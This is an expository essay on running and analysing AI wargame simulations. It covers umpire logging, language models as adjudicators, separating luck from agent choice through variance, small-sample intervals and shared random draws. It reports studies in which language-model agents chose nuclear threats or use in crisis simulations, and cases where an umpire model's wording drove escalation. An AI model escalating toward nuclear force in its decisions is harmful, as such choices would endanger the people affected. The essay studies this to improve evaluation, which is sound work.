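Written orders are the oldest safeguard against confusing what a commander ordered with what the troops ended up doing. Reisswitz's players handed theirs over before the umpire rolled the dice. An AI simulation does the same if it saves the agent's chosen action before it randomly draws an accident, but the saved choices help readers only if the results tables include them, and Payne's tables did not.

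A record of the roll is of little use without the odds. A useful entry for the frigate would give the order to pass the battery, the four missiles at 25% each, the four rolls, the result, and any change the umpire made afterwards. A reader could then see that the captain accepted a 26% risk, whatever happened to the ship. If Okumiya's log had survived in this form, historians could calculate how unlikely nine hits were under the navy's own rules.

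In free games the umpire should write down reasons too. Epstein describes a fault that CNA, an American research organisation, calls the "hand wave", in which events in the game break its rules because the umpires have lost track of their own assumptions. CNA recommends recording the main assumptions behind each ruling. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* treats recording results, and the reasoning behind them, as a critical part of every wargame that organisers should plan and pay for in advance. The UK handbook adds a log that participants can fill in throughout the game, because by the end they will have forgotten much of what they learned.

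After the game, the organisers hold an after-action review. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that outcomes matter less in professional games than press reports suggest, and that designers study how events unfolded more than how they ended. Mouat similarly writes in the slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that players need to know who won, but that learning from failure usually matters more. A good review would question captains equally closely whether their frigates sank or came through unharmed.

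It would also ask for the reasons behind each decision. Downes-Martin argues that designers are wrong to make players' decisions the main output of a game, and values the reasoning behind those decisions more. A captain who knew about the 26% risk and accepted it for a good purpose could give the same order as one who never considered the missiles. An agent's reasoning may show whether it understood the risk.

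### Playing the game again

In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published the results of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran it 24 times under written rules. They changed the assumptions between runs, including whether the United States fought and how much Japan helped. In most runs the invasion failed, with heavy losses on every side, but it succeeded when Taiwan fought alone.

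A single run could not have shown that American intervention mattered so much. But the 24 runs were played by different people and divided among several sets of assumptions, so each case had only a few runs. They can show the effect of a major assumption, but not how often luck alone would reverse the result in a given scenario.

The UK handbook describes a cruder test, in a business wargame that FMC, an American manufacturer of armoured vehicles, commissioned about a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would be better. The head of the company disliked this and made them repeat the game several times with different basic assumptions, but they kept reaching the same conclusion, and he eventually accepted it. His motive was no better than the one critics attribute to Ugaki, but he changed the assumptions and let the players work out the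 result again, which made their conclusion more credible.

Human games can rarely be repeated this many times. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that players have different backgrounds, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to account for everything. The NATO handbook lists lack of reproducibility among the basic limits of wargaming.

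Language models remove much of that limit because a researcher can run the same game thousands of times. NATO's definition of a wargame would exclude games played only by models, since it requires human players and classes automated decision-making as computer-assisted analysis. That exclusion matters little when the aim is to learn how a model behaves.

### When a language model is the umpire

A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication during the 2026 academic year, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). Earlier games with strict rules and burdensome adjudication had produced mixed results. Prussian umpires gave up their tables for much the same reason, but replaced them with the judgement of experienced officers.

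Rivera and colleagues' 2024 game, an early example of a model as umpire, combined rigid and free adjudication. The rigid part was the fixed changes to each nation's figures. The free part was the world model's daily summaries, which the agents read before choosing again.

GPT-3.5 wrote these summaries in every game, whichever model was playing. The researchers chose it over GPT-4 to save money, and wrote that they did not expect the choice to affect the results significantly. An umpire that is consistent because its temperature is set to zero can still be biased. If GPT-3.5 tended to describe naval exercises as threats, it would do so in all ten runs of a scenario, and averaging over the runs would not remove the bias.

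Using the same umpire for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the umpire, GPT-3.5, was also one of the five models playing. It had the highest average escalation score in all three scenarios, and in its games a copy of the same model wrote the news. The comparison cannot separate GPT-3.5's own readiness to escalate from any effect of using the same model as player and umpire. Rivera and colleagues published their code, so another researcher could test for that effect by replacing the umpire.

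GPT-4-Base, a model without safety training, relied on the umpire even more. The researchers could not fit the history of past actions into its prompt, so its agents learned about earlier moves mainly from GPT-3.5's accounts. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of its actions, compared with about 0.2% or less for the other models. The results did not change significantly when the researchers varied the prompts, so the umpire probably does not explain most of that gap.

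Their scoring method also limited the umpire's influence. They calculated escalation from the actions that agents chose, so GPT-3.5, as umpire, could affect a nation's score only by influencing what the agents chose next. In Payne's tables, by contrast, accidents raised the figures directly.

That indirect effect may still be large. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warn that in an open-ended wargame a model's language can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes real in the game. They identify five failure modes:

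- decision laundering
- adjudication opacity
- role collapse
- escalation through adjudication
- failure of strategic imagination

Opacity and escalation through adjudication concern the umpire most directly. Suppose Blue orders a routine patrol near a disputed island, and the umpire writes that Red's government "sees the patrol as preparation for an invasion". Red's agent mobilises its army in response, and Blue's agent does the same. Blue chose a mild action, the program executed it unchanged, and no accident occurred. The umpire's sentence started the escalation, but a log of orders and dice rolls would not include it. If nobody recorded why the umpire wrote that sentence, the adjudication would also be opaque.

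An umpire can also escalate a game by leaving out some of the consequences of war. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery (2021), who found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use and suggested that the computer models gave too little weight to the non-material costs of war. A language model acting as umpire might have a similar effect if it described captured territory at length and barely mentioned the dead, though it could equally emphasise the deaths and make the agents more cautious.

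Matlin and Riedl conclude that nobody should use open-ended wargames to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for safety that others can check. They think these games should be used today to stress-test the models that might influence decisions. Payne used wargames in roughly that way, as did Rivera and colleagues. But a stress test has the same weakness if the umpire supplies some of the aggression.

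### Which human practices carry over

Record-keeping carries over well to AI simulations because a program can save every order, probability, random draw and written reason without slowing the game. Changing the umpire is also easier than in a human wargame, where organisers have to find another expert. A researcher can have a different model rule on the same logged moves with the same dice, as Epstein did, and measure how many results change.

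A fluent explanation from an AI judge doesn't show that the judge would give the same ruling again. In Epstein's tests, the program logged the judge's reasoning with each ruling, but the same judge sometimes reached the opposite result when it considered the same action a second time. Human umpires rationalise too, but players in the room can challenge them, whereas the agents in most AI games receive the umpire's text as fact.

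Models can also apply the same instructions very differently when those instructions leave room for judgement. Epstein told two models to start from the number in the rules and adjust it where the arguments justified it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the original number in 93% of its rulings, and Claude Opus 5 kept it in 16%. Both were given a semi-rigid method, but Gemini applied it almost rigidly. A report that describes only the method would omit this difference.

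Epstein also adapted Mouat's group estimate by taking the median of four models from different developers. In a human group, a wide spread of estimates shows the organisers that a ruling is uncertain, but the spread among the models did not show which rulings were fragile, even when the models were allowed to answer "not sure". This single test used nine runs of a scripted game, so it does not rule out model panels, but agreement among four models may not mean the same as agreement among four officers.

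A free umpire in a military game is normally an expert who knows the whole situation. Epstein's judges saw only a briefing, the standard of evidence in force, the proposed action with its arguments, the players' resources, and their own earlier rulings. Giving a model judge more material may help, but the order in which it reads evidence can also affect its verdict. Cohen doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game as a professional would. Most of Cohen's reasons concern models as players, which have no personal grudges and do not forget things as people do. Those reasons are weaker when the game is meant to study model players.

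Keeping the umpire impartial requires separate precautions. Epstein cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Epstein scripted the players, so no model had to judge the play of a model from its own developer. In a game between live agents, the simplest precaution is to choose an umpire from a developer that has no model in the game.

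The order of events matters most in handling chance. In Epstein's game, the judge sets the odds before the program applies the die roll. A model acting as judge can still set biased odds, but they appear in the log, where anyone can question them, and the model cannot soften a result it dislikes the way Ugaki did.

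## Measuring how much of the variation comes from chance

With a log of every choice and every random draw, a researcher can check single rulings and also measure how much chance matters across many runs. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much results differ. If a run scores 1 for war and 0 for no war, and war has probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The toy-game agent Bold, which picks rung 2 or rung 3 at random, goes to war in 5% of games, so the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475.

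### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher fixes one schedule ω and runs the agent on it many times. The results now differ only because of the agent's own sampling, ξ. Let *m*(ω) be the average result on that schedule and μ the average over all schedules. The distance between any one result *R* and μ then has two parts:

*R* − μ = [*R* − *m*(ω)] + [*m*(ω) − μ]

Squaring both sides and averaging over all runs gives the variance. The cross term vanishes, because *R* − *m*(ω) averages to zero on every schedule. This leaves the law of total variance:

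Var(*R*) = Var[*m*(ω)] + average over schedules of Var(*R* | ω)

Sakib calls the term for differences between schedules σ²env and the term for differences within a schedule σ²pol. The luck share λ is the fraction of the total that the schedule explains:

λ = σ²env / (σ²env + σ²pol)

λ is 1 when the schedule determines the result and 0 when every schedule gives the same average result. It is undefined if the results never vary.

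The toy game has only two schedules, so the calculation is short.

| Schedule | Probability | Bold's chance of war | Variance on this schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The variance between schedules is 0.9 × (0 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05)², or 0.0225. The average variance within a schedule is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. Bold's luck share is therefore 0.0225 / 0.0475, or about 47%.

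Only part of the other 53% comes from Bold's choice alone. Sakib warns that σ²pol is "not pure skill", because it includes the interaction between the agent and the environment. We can separate the two in the toy game. Averaged over accidents, choosing rung 2 never leads to war and choosing rung 3 leads to war 10% of the time. These two equally likely probabilities, 0 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.0025, which is the part due to the choice alone. The rest of σ²pol is interaction, because an accident causes war after rung 3 but not after rung 2.

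| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 0.0225 | 47% |
| Choice alone | 0.0025 | 5% |
| Interaction | 0.0225 | 47% |
| Total | 0.0475 | 100% (after rounding) |

### Why these are not shares of blame

Each war happens only if Bold chooses rung 3 and an accident occurs, so removing either would prevent every war. The 5% therefore does not mean that Bold's choices hardly matter, and no percentage can divide responsibility for the wars between those choices and the accidents.

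A third agent, Reckless, always chooses rung 3, so it goes to war in 10% of games, twice as often as Bold. Its choice never varies, so all the variation in its results comes from accidents and its luck share is 100%. Using the luck share to measure blame would therefore mean blaming the other two agents but not Reckless, the most dangerous of the three.

The shares also depend on the designer's settings and on which outcome is measured. If accidents happened half the time, Bold's luck share would fall from 47% to 33% and the share for choice alone would rise from 5% to 33%, even though Bold's policy stayed the same. If the outcome is the rung on which the game ends, rather than whether there is a war, the schedule explains 26% of the variance and Bold's choice explains 74%. There is no interaction, because an accident adds one rung whatever Bold chose.

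A luck share therefore describes one agent in one game with one measure of the outcome. Researchers can use it to show how misleading a single result from that game could be, but not to rank agents by how dangerous they are.

### The K-by-M design

In a real simulation nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the researcher has to estimate the two terms from runs. The researcher draws *K* schedules and runs the agent *M* times on each, which gives a table of results with *K* rows and *M* columns.

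The researcher first calculates the variance within each row and averages these to get the mean square within, MSwithin, which estimates σ²pol. The next step is to calculate the variance of the *K* row averages and multiply it by *M* to get the mean square between, MSbetween. Row averages would differ somewhat even if the schedule had no effect, because each is an average of only *M* random results. The estimate of σ²env removes that part:

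σ²env = (MSbetween − MSwithin) / *M*, or zero if this is negative

A variance cannot be negative, so it is reasonable to set negative estimates to zero, but doing so introduces a bias. When the schedule has no effect, the estimates should fall on both sides of zero, so raising the negative ones to zero pushes the average above zero. Sakib reports that this adds about 0.03 to the luck share for 8-by-8 tables when the true value is zero, and does not correct the published figures for it.

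Sakib used *K* = 8 and *M* = 8 on 16 tasks in a simulated back office, where an agent handles orders and refunds with software tools that sometimes fail. The average luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. The tools' failure rate stayed the same, so the increase does not mean the environment became less predictable. When an agent behaves more consistently, as Reckless does, the environment accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Sakib did not test whether this explains the increase.

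These values are not typical of agents in general, because Sakib adjusted the mix of failures until luck had a noticeable effect. An early version of the environment gave a luck share of 0.03, no more than clipping alone would produce. That measurement revealed several defects, including test tasks where scores had hit a limit and could hardly vary.

When accidents are rare, a researcher who draws schedules at random needs many of them. With only eight schedules for the toy game, there would be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none included an accident. All 64 runs would then end without war, and Bold's luck share would be undefined. It is better to run equal numbers of games with and without an accident, then weight the results by the known probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

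The design is also a poor way to estimate an agent's average war rate, because runs on the same schedule share the same luck. Sakib quotes a standard formula under which *M* runs on one schedule are worth *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)λ) independent runs. For Bold, eight runs on one schedule are worth about 1.9 independent runs, and the full 64 are worth about 15. A researcher who wants only the average should draw a new schedule for every run. But calculating a luck share requires at least two runs per schedule, because a single run gives no variance within a row.

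### Separating the interaction

To separate the interaction from the agent's own variation, a researcher has to run every combination of choice and draw more than once. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulties in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model write reward functions, which are programs that score an agent during training, and then trained agents with different random seeds to find out whether final performance depended more on the function or on the seed.

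They first fixed one seed and varied the function, then fixed one function and varied the seed. Some of the resulting "shares" exceeded 100%, and the largest was 440%. The toy game has the same problem. The variance due to Bold's choice is 0.25, or 526% of the total, if a researcher fixes the schedule that includes an accident, and zero if the researcher fixes the one without. Neither figure is very informative about the game as a whole.

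Wang and colleagues then trained all 25 combinations of five functions and five seeds on four tasks. This kept the shares between 0% and 100%, but with one run per combination they could not distinguish the interaction between function and seed from leftover noise. The estimates were also very imprecise. On one task, the function's share was 50%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 90%. The intervals in an escalation study with a 5-by-5 table should be about as wide.

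Chance is harder to separate from the agent's choices in long games, because later choices respond to earlier chance events. Once a chance event has changed the crisis, the researcher cannot hold the remaining choices fixed without applying them to a situation the agent never saw. For whole games, researchers can usually estimate cleanly only the share of variation that comes from chance.

Even that may understate the role of chance. If the opponent is a language model whose sampling the researcher cannot replay, its random moves count towards σ²pol, as do variations from the umpire and the serving software. Other tests can isolate some of these effects.

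### Judging the same transcript again

A researcher can measure how much a model judge's scores vary by having it score the same finished transcripts several times. The agent's behaviour is the same each time, so any change in the scores comes from the judge.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports chance variation on a benchmark from Apple in which agents use software tools to act on images. Across three scorings of the same transcripts, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Across three repeats of the whole test, with new runs by the agents, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6.

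They conclude that both sources of noise are small, which is fair for an average over 258 tasks, but we can't tell from these figures which source is larger. A complete rerun includes the judge's variation as well as the agent's, so its scores should vary at least as much as those from rescoring alone, yet for Kimi they varied less. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the variances would attribute about 60% of the total to the judge. Three repetitions are too few to support either comparison. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.95 is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.5 to 6.

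In other benchmarks, too, a judge's scores vary little when it grades the same material again. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) sampled three responses per question and graded each three times. The variance from sampling new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from regrading, so extra money is better spent on new responses. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, attributes little of its variance to randomness in the judge.

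*CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in one benchmark's scores to the judge. This finding is compatible with the results above because it concerns differences between judges, whereas the other studies measured how much scores changed when the same judge or panel rescored. A judge can be consistent and still be much stricter than another, which rescoring with the same judge cannot reveal. In Ma and colleagues' study, Kimi's success rate was 41.5% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge and 50.4% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. That gap was about ten times the variation from rescoring, although the ranking of the agents barely changed.

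An umpire in an escalation game needs both checks, partly because its rulings change what the players see next, whereas a benchmark judge scores a run after it ends. Rescoring a saved turn shows how often the ruling would change, but not how much a different ruling would change the rest of the game.

### Sampling one decision many times

A researcher can isolate the variation that comes from the agent's own sampling by freezing the game at one turn. The researcher saves everything the agent would read at that point, sends it to the agent many times, and records each chosen action without carrying it out. No accident, opponent or umpire intervenes, so the recorded choices estimate the agent's policy in that position, apart from any small effects of the serving software. In this test, Bold would choose rung 2 about half the time and rung 3 the rest. Touchent's 30 runs of a single nuclear decision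 were this kind of test.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) published an early study of this variation, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models, all now superseded, the same briefing on a crisis over Taiwan and asked for written advice to the American president. They collected 20 replies at a time and scored every pair for difference in meaning, where 0 means identical and 0.25 or more means at least some real difference. All five models scored clearly above 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the differences, but the four models tested that way all still scored at least 0.25.

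Shrivastava and colleagues also measured variation at a later point in the crisis. They kept one reply to the first briefing fixed, added an incident in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and sampled 20 responses to the incident. The advice varied less, and they suggest this is because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options.

Their score measures how much replies differ, but not whether one is more dangerous than another. In an example with a high score of 0.73, both replies from GPT-4 recommended working through the United Nations. One also withdrew a damaged destroyer, while the other paid for automated defences and allowed the use of flares and sound cannons. The plans differ, but neither is close to war. To study escalation, researchers need to measure how far apart the actions are on the escalation ladder.

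Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, solved this by offering fixed options. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The team varied the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, for about 380,000 responses. Each prompt involves a single decision and no chance mechanics.

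The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 2% of the time. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts. This rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

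All five runs can agree on as few as 43% of prompts even when a model usually gives the same answer. A model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would agree with itself in all five runs only about 42% of the time. The real models' consistency varied across prompts. At least four runs agreed on 67% of prompts, compared with about 82% for the hypothetical model, so some prompts must have been much closer to a toss-up. Five runs also miss many rare choices. A model with a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option in each run would not choose one in any of five runs 59% of the time.

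Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options rather than from sampling, because the team shuffled them before every run. The effect of order was probably small, since each of the five positions should receive 20% of the escalation answers if order makes no difference, and the actual shares ranged from 16.5% to 22.7%.

DeepSeek gave 78% of its nuclear answers on prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. Jensen and colleagues say that much of its high rate of nuclear answers therefore "reflects instability". That is true, but the rate is still real, because the variation comes mainly from DeepSeek's own policy. Consistency isn't reassuring by itself either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) advises evaluators to repeat each prompt, because a single run can misrepresent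 a model's tendencies, and cautions against treating the results as a ranking.

### Two wars in fourteen games

Small samples would leave the rates uncertain even in a game with no accidents. In Payne's nuclear crisis tournament, each model has only 14 entries. An exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed result. For two wars in 14 entries, the lower limit is the rate at which two or more wars would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

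| | All-out nuclear wars, executed | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 14 | 14% | 2% to 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 14 | 7% | 0.2% to 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 14 | 0% | 0% to 23% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. If GPT-5.2 and Claude had the same war rate, and two wars occurred among their 28 entries, both wars would belong to the same model about 48% of the time. The published gap of 14% to 0% is therefore no evidence of a difference, even with the two accidents included. If only chosen actions count, GPT-5.2 also has 0 wars in 14 entries, and its interval is the same as Claude's.

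Even these intervals assume 14 independent games under the same conditions, but the two entries from a model's game against itself share a crisis, a history and any accidents, and the scenarios differ. Both of GPT-5.2's wars happened in its eight entries from games with a deadline, so its executed war rate under a deadline is 25%, with an interval from 3% to 65%.

### Why turns do not count as separate games

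Counting turns instead of games overstates the sample size, because an agent reads the history before it acts, and one early accident or threat can affect every later turn in the same game. The tournament had 329 turns, or about 219 actions per model, but those actions are not independent. Ten nuclear threats in one long standoff are much weaker evidence of a disposition than one threat in each of ten separate crises.

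The formula for runs that share a schedule gives a rough idea of the loss. Games in the tournament averaged about 16 turns. If the correlation between actions in the same game were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, 219 actions would give about as much information as 40 independent ones. At 0.5, they would give about as much as 26.

Pooling turns also gives long games more weight. Games without a deadline lasted 21.6 turns on average, and games with one lasted 11.1. The nine games without a deadline therefore make up 43% of the games but about 59% of the turns. GPT-5.2 was much more cautious without a deadline, so a rate per turn would make it look more cautious than a rate per game would.

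The usual solution is to treat the whole game as the unit. A researcher can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means drawing games at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculating the figure thousands of times, always keeping each game's turns together. Sakib resamples tasks in the same way, keeping all the schedules for a task together, and Jensen and colleagues resample scenarios, because the responses to one scenario resemble each other.

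The bootstrap fails when the outcome never happened. Any sample drawn from Claude's 14 games without an all-out war also contains no all-out war, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The exact method gives a more realistic upper limit of 23%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 independent games without an all-out war.

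## Comparing agents on the same draws and correcting scores for luck

A researcher who cannot run 72 games per agent can learn more from each game. One method gives every agent the same random draws. Another estimates how much luck changed each agent's score and subtracts that amount.

### Duplicate bridge

In an ordinary game of bridge, the partnership with the better cards usually wins. Tournament organisers avoid this with duplicate bridge. They keep the four hands of each deal in a holder and pass it from table to table, so many partnerships play the same cards. A partnership scores well if it does better than the others who held those cards, even if the cards were poor.

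Paired runs do the same for agents in a simulation. Statisticians call the technique common random numbers. Its benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference between two results, *A* and *B*:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), measures how much the two results rise and fall together. It is zero when each agent has its own schedule. When the agents share a schedule, accidents that raise both results make the covariance positive, so the difference between the results varies less.

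When the toy game is scored by executed rung, accidents add a variance of 0.09 to each agent's result, and Bold's choice between rungs 2 and 3 adds another 0.25 to Bold's. With separate draws, the difference between Bold and Cautious has a variance of 0.34 + 0.09, or 0.43. With shared draws, an accident raises both agents by one rung and cancels out, which leaves a variance of 0.25. About 58 pairs of games with shared draws therefore estimate the difference as precisely as 100 pairs with separate draws.

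Pairing helps less if the agents respond differently to the same luck. If the outcome is war or no war, sharing draws with Cautious doesn't reduce the variance of the comparison, because Cautious can never reach war. Pairing can also make a comparison noisier. If a storm stops one agent's naval blockade but hides another agent's surprise attack, the same draw pushes their results in opposite directions and the covariance is negative.

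### Why one seed is not enough

Starting both runs from the same seed gives corresponding events the same draws only until the agents act differently. An ordinary random number generator produces a fixed sequence from each seed, and each event takes the next number in that sequence, whatever the event is.

Suppose a program draws a number only when an agent makes a nuclear threat, and an accident happens if the number is below 0.10. The random seed produces 0.42, then 0.03. An agent called Hasty threatens on turns 1 and 2, and an agent called Patient threatens only on turn 2.

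| | Hasty | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Threat, draws 0.42, no accident | Conventional action, no draw |
| Turn 2 | Threat, draws 0.03, accident | Threat, draws 0.42, no accident |

On turn 2 both agents make the same threat under the same seed, but only Hasty has an accident, because their random draws no longer match after a single turn.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in models of epidemics. In its example, the program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 catches a disease. If so, it uses the second to set an incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 falls ill. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program has no incubation time to set, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore make person 2 ill, although nothing in the model connects them. Even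 a vaccine with no effect can change who falls ill later, if the program draws a number to check whether it worked.

Each simulation still gives correct averages by itself, but the covariance between matched runs may fall to zero or turn negative, which would make comparisons between them less precise.

The remedy is to tie each draw to an event instead of to a position on the list. The program feeds the seed and a label for the event, such as "turn 2, State A, accident", into a function that always returns the same number for the same input. Hasty and Patient then get the same number on turn 2. If Patient never uses the number for turn 1, its other draws stay the same. An older remedy, keeping a separate list for each class of event, only partly solves the problem because draws within a class can still become misaligned.

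Runs should share the random draw that decides whether an accident happens, rather than the accident itself. In Payne's nuclear crisis game, the accident rate rises from 5% to 15% with the model's own risk rating. If two models share a draw below 0.05, both have an accident whatever their ratings, and if the draw is 0.15 or above, neither does. In between, a model has an accident only if its rating raises the rate above the draw. A higher rating can add an accident but never remove one, so a researcher can see exactly which accidents the ratings caused.

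Researchers still have to decide which events count as the same. If one agent orders a naval patrol on turn 5 and another orders a missile test, a label made of the turn and the side gives both orders the same draw, which treats luck as depending only on who acts and when. Adding the type of action to the label gives them different draws, which makes sense if a navigation error at sea has nothing to do with a faulty missile. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice about patients and health workers in a clinic, and argue that nobody can automate it. If the labels are too detailed, few events match and the runs are hardly paired at all. Labels should also leave out anything that depends on earlier play, such as the current level of tension, or the agents' past choices will again change which draws they get.

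An easy way to test whether the draws are properly tied to events is to add an event that draws a number and does nothing with it. If any result changes, the draws are not properly tied, though an unchanged result does not prove that they are.

### Shared luck in training

Sakib used event labels to study whether giving attempts the same luck helps a model learn, as well as making comparisons fairer. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from attempts that scored above the group's average. If a tool breaks in one attempt but works in another, this comparison partly rewards luck.

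Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model in the simulated back office, with eight attempts at each task. All eight attempts shared a schedule in one design, and each had its own in the other. The event labels contained the tool, the record it acted on, and how many times the agent had already made that request. They left out free text, so an agent could not escape a broken tool by rewording its request. An early version had tied failures to a call's position in the run, the fault that Buffalo and colleagues describe.

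Sharing a schedule made the comparisons less noisy. For two runs of the same agent, it cuts the variance of the difference in their scores by a fraction equal to the luck share. At the luck shares Sakib measured before training, a researcher using separate schedules would need about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

The effect was clearest when Sakib had the grader mark 10% of correct results as failures. With separate schedules, 55.8% of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct received mixed grades, so training penalised correct work. A shared schedule prevented this because the grader marked all eight attempts the same way.

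Better comparisons did not reliably produce faster learning. Before most of the runs began, Sakib decided that sharing schedules would count as a success only if it raised the success rate, averaged over all of training, by at least 3 percentage points and all three pairs of training runs favoured sharing.

| | Average advantage during training (95% interval) | Final success, shared | Final success, separate |
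|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that fail | 3.7 points (−0.4 to 7.8) | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Grader that errs | 0.3 points (−2.9 to 3.3) | 89.4% | 88.0% |

Neither experiment met the criterion. In the experiment with failing tools, the average was high enough, but one pair of runs slightly favoured separate schedules. The final scores, however, favoured sharing in all three pairs, by 1 to 10 points, though three pairs are too few to settle the matter.

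Sharing a schedule also has a drawback in training. If the schedule is so harsh that all eight attempts fail, there is no difference in scores for the model to learn from. With failing tools, every attempt got the same score in 52% to 54% of the groups with a shared schedule, against about 13% of the others.

Sakib also built a small theoretical example in which sharing lowers the variance of the difference between two scores by 9% but makes the size of the training step 2.2 times as variable. This happens because a shared grading error removes the training signal from the whole group at once, whereas separate errors tend to remove only part of it. In the real training runs, however, Sakib found that sharing made the basic training step 21% to 63% less variable at all eight saved stages of the model.

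These complications matter less for evaluating finished agents, because the evaluator wants the difference between two scores, and sharing draws improves that estimate most dependably.

### Forty shared seeds

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) planned a paired evaluation that would test every method on the same 300 seeds. Each seed fixes a game's hidden starting state, the errors in what the agent observes at each step, and any other chance events. Each game would also run three times with different seeds for the language model's own sampling. Their engine calculates the probability of each hidden state and passes only those probabilities to the model, which then chooses an action.

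The budget allowed 40 seeds and one run of each. In one game, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for the tiger, with 85% accuracy, before opening a door. GPT-4o, an older model, avoided the tiger in 38 of 40 games with the engine and in 32 of 40 without it.

The strength of this evidence depends on which seeds the model failed on. If the two seeds it failed with the engine were also among those it failed without it, the two methods differ on six seeds, all in the engine's favour. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the failures with and without the engine fell on different seeds, the methods differ on ten, with eight in the engine's favour and two against. This is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce a split that lopsided about 11% of the time. The totals don't show whether the failures overlapped, but a reader could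 check the published logs for each seed.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also write that only the engine's interval for average reward excludes zero, but their table gives that interval as −4.41 to 8.24, which includes zero. Either way, an interval for the seed-by-seed difference would be more useful, because only that interval benefits from pairing.

### When identical requests get different answers

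Shared draws control the randomness in the simulation but not in the language models' replies. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) have a model write a program that reproduces the rules of a small game from examples of play. They sent a byte-identical request to a hosted model 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program. Of the 50 programs, 18 (36%) matched the game's rules exactly, compared with 14 of 25 (56%) when the researchers varied the seed. The difference between those rates may be due to chance, but fixing the seed clearly did not make the model return the same program each time.

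The main reason is again the changing batch size on a shared server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests, but a researcher can't control what other people send.

A researcher can get different answers to the same request even when no one else is using the server. *Same Request, Different Answer* sends every request alone, which rules out batching as a cause, and examines what happens when a server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the rounding. Escalation games are exposed to this because each turn repeats the scenario and the history so far. In the second run of a pair, the server may reuse stored work on text that it had to process from scratch in the first.

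Some software can prevent these differences. *CoRun* (2026) reports a method that gave identical results whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, for all 32 prompts tested on each of three models. But the answers were at most eight tokens long, and an agent in a crisis game writes far more. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that an earlier approach slows every request, including those that don't need identical answers, and suggests that this may be why such methods are mostly confined to debugging and verification. Researchers who use a model hosted by a provider usually can't choose the serving software.

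The tested agent's own sampling is part of its policy, so a researcher should let it vary and measure it. In the toy game, the variance of 0.25 that remains after pairing comes entirely from Bold's choices. Variation in opponents and umpires is a bigger problem. If the opponent is a hosted model, it may answer the same move differently in the two runs, and the games then diverge even though their accidents still match. Duplicate bridge has the same weakness, since players at different tables hold the same cards against different opponents.

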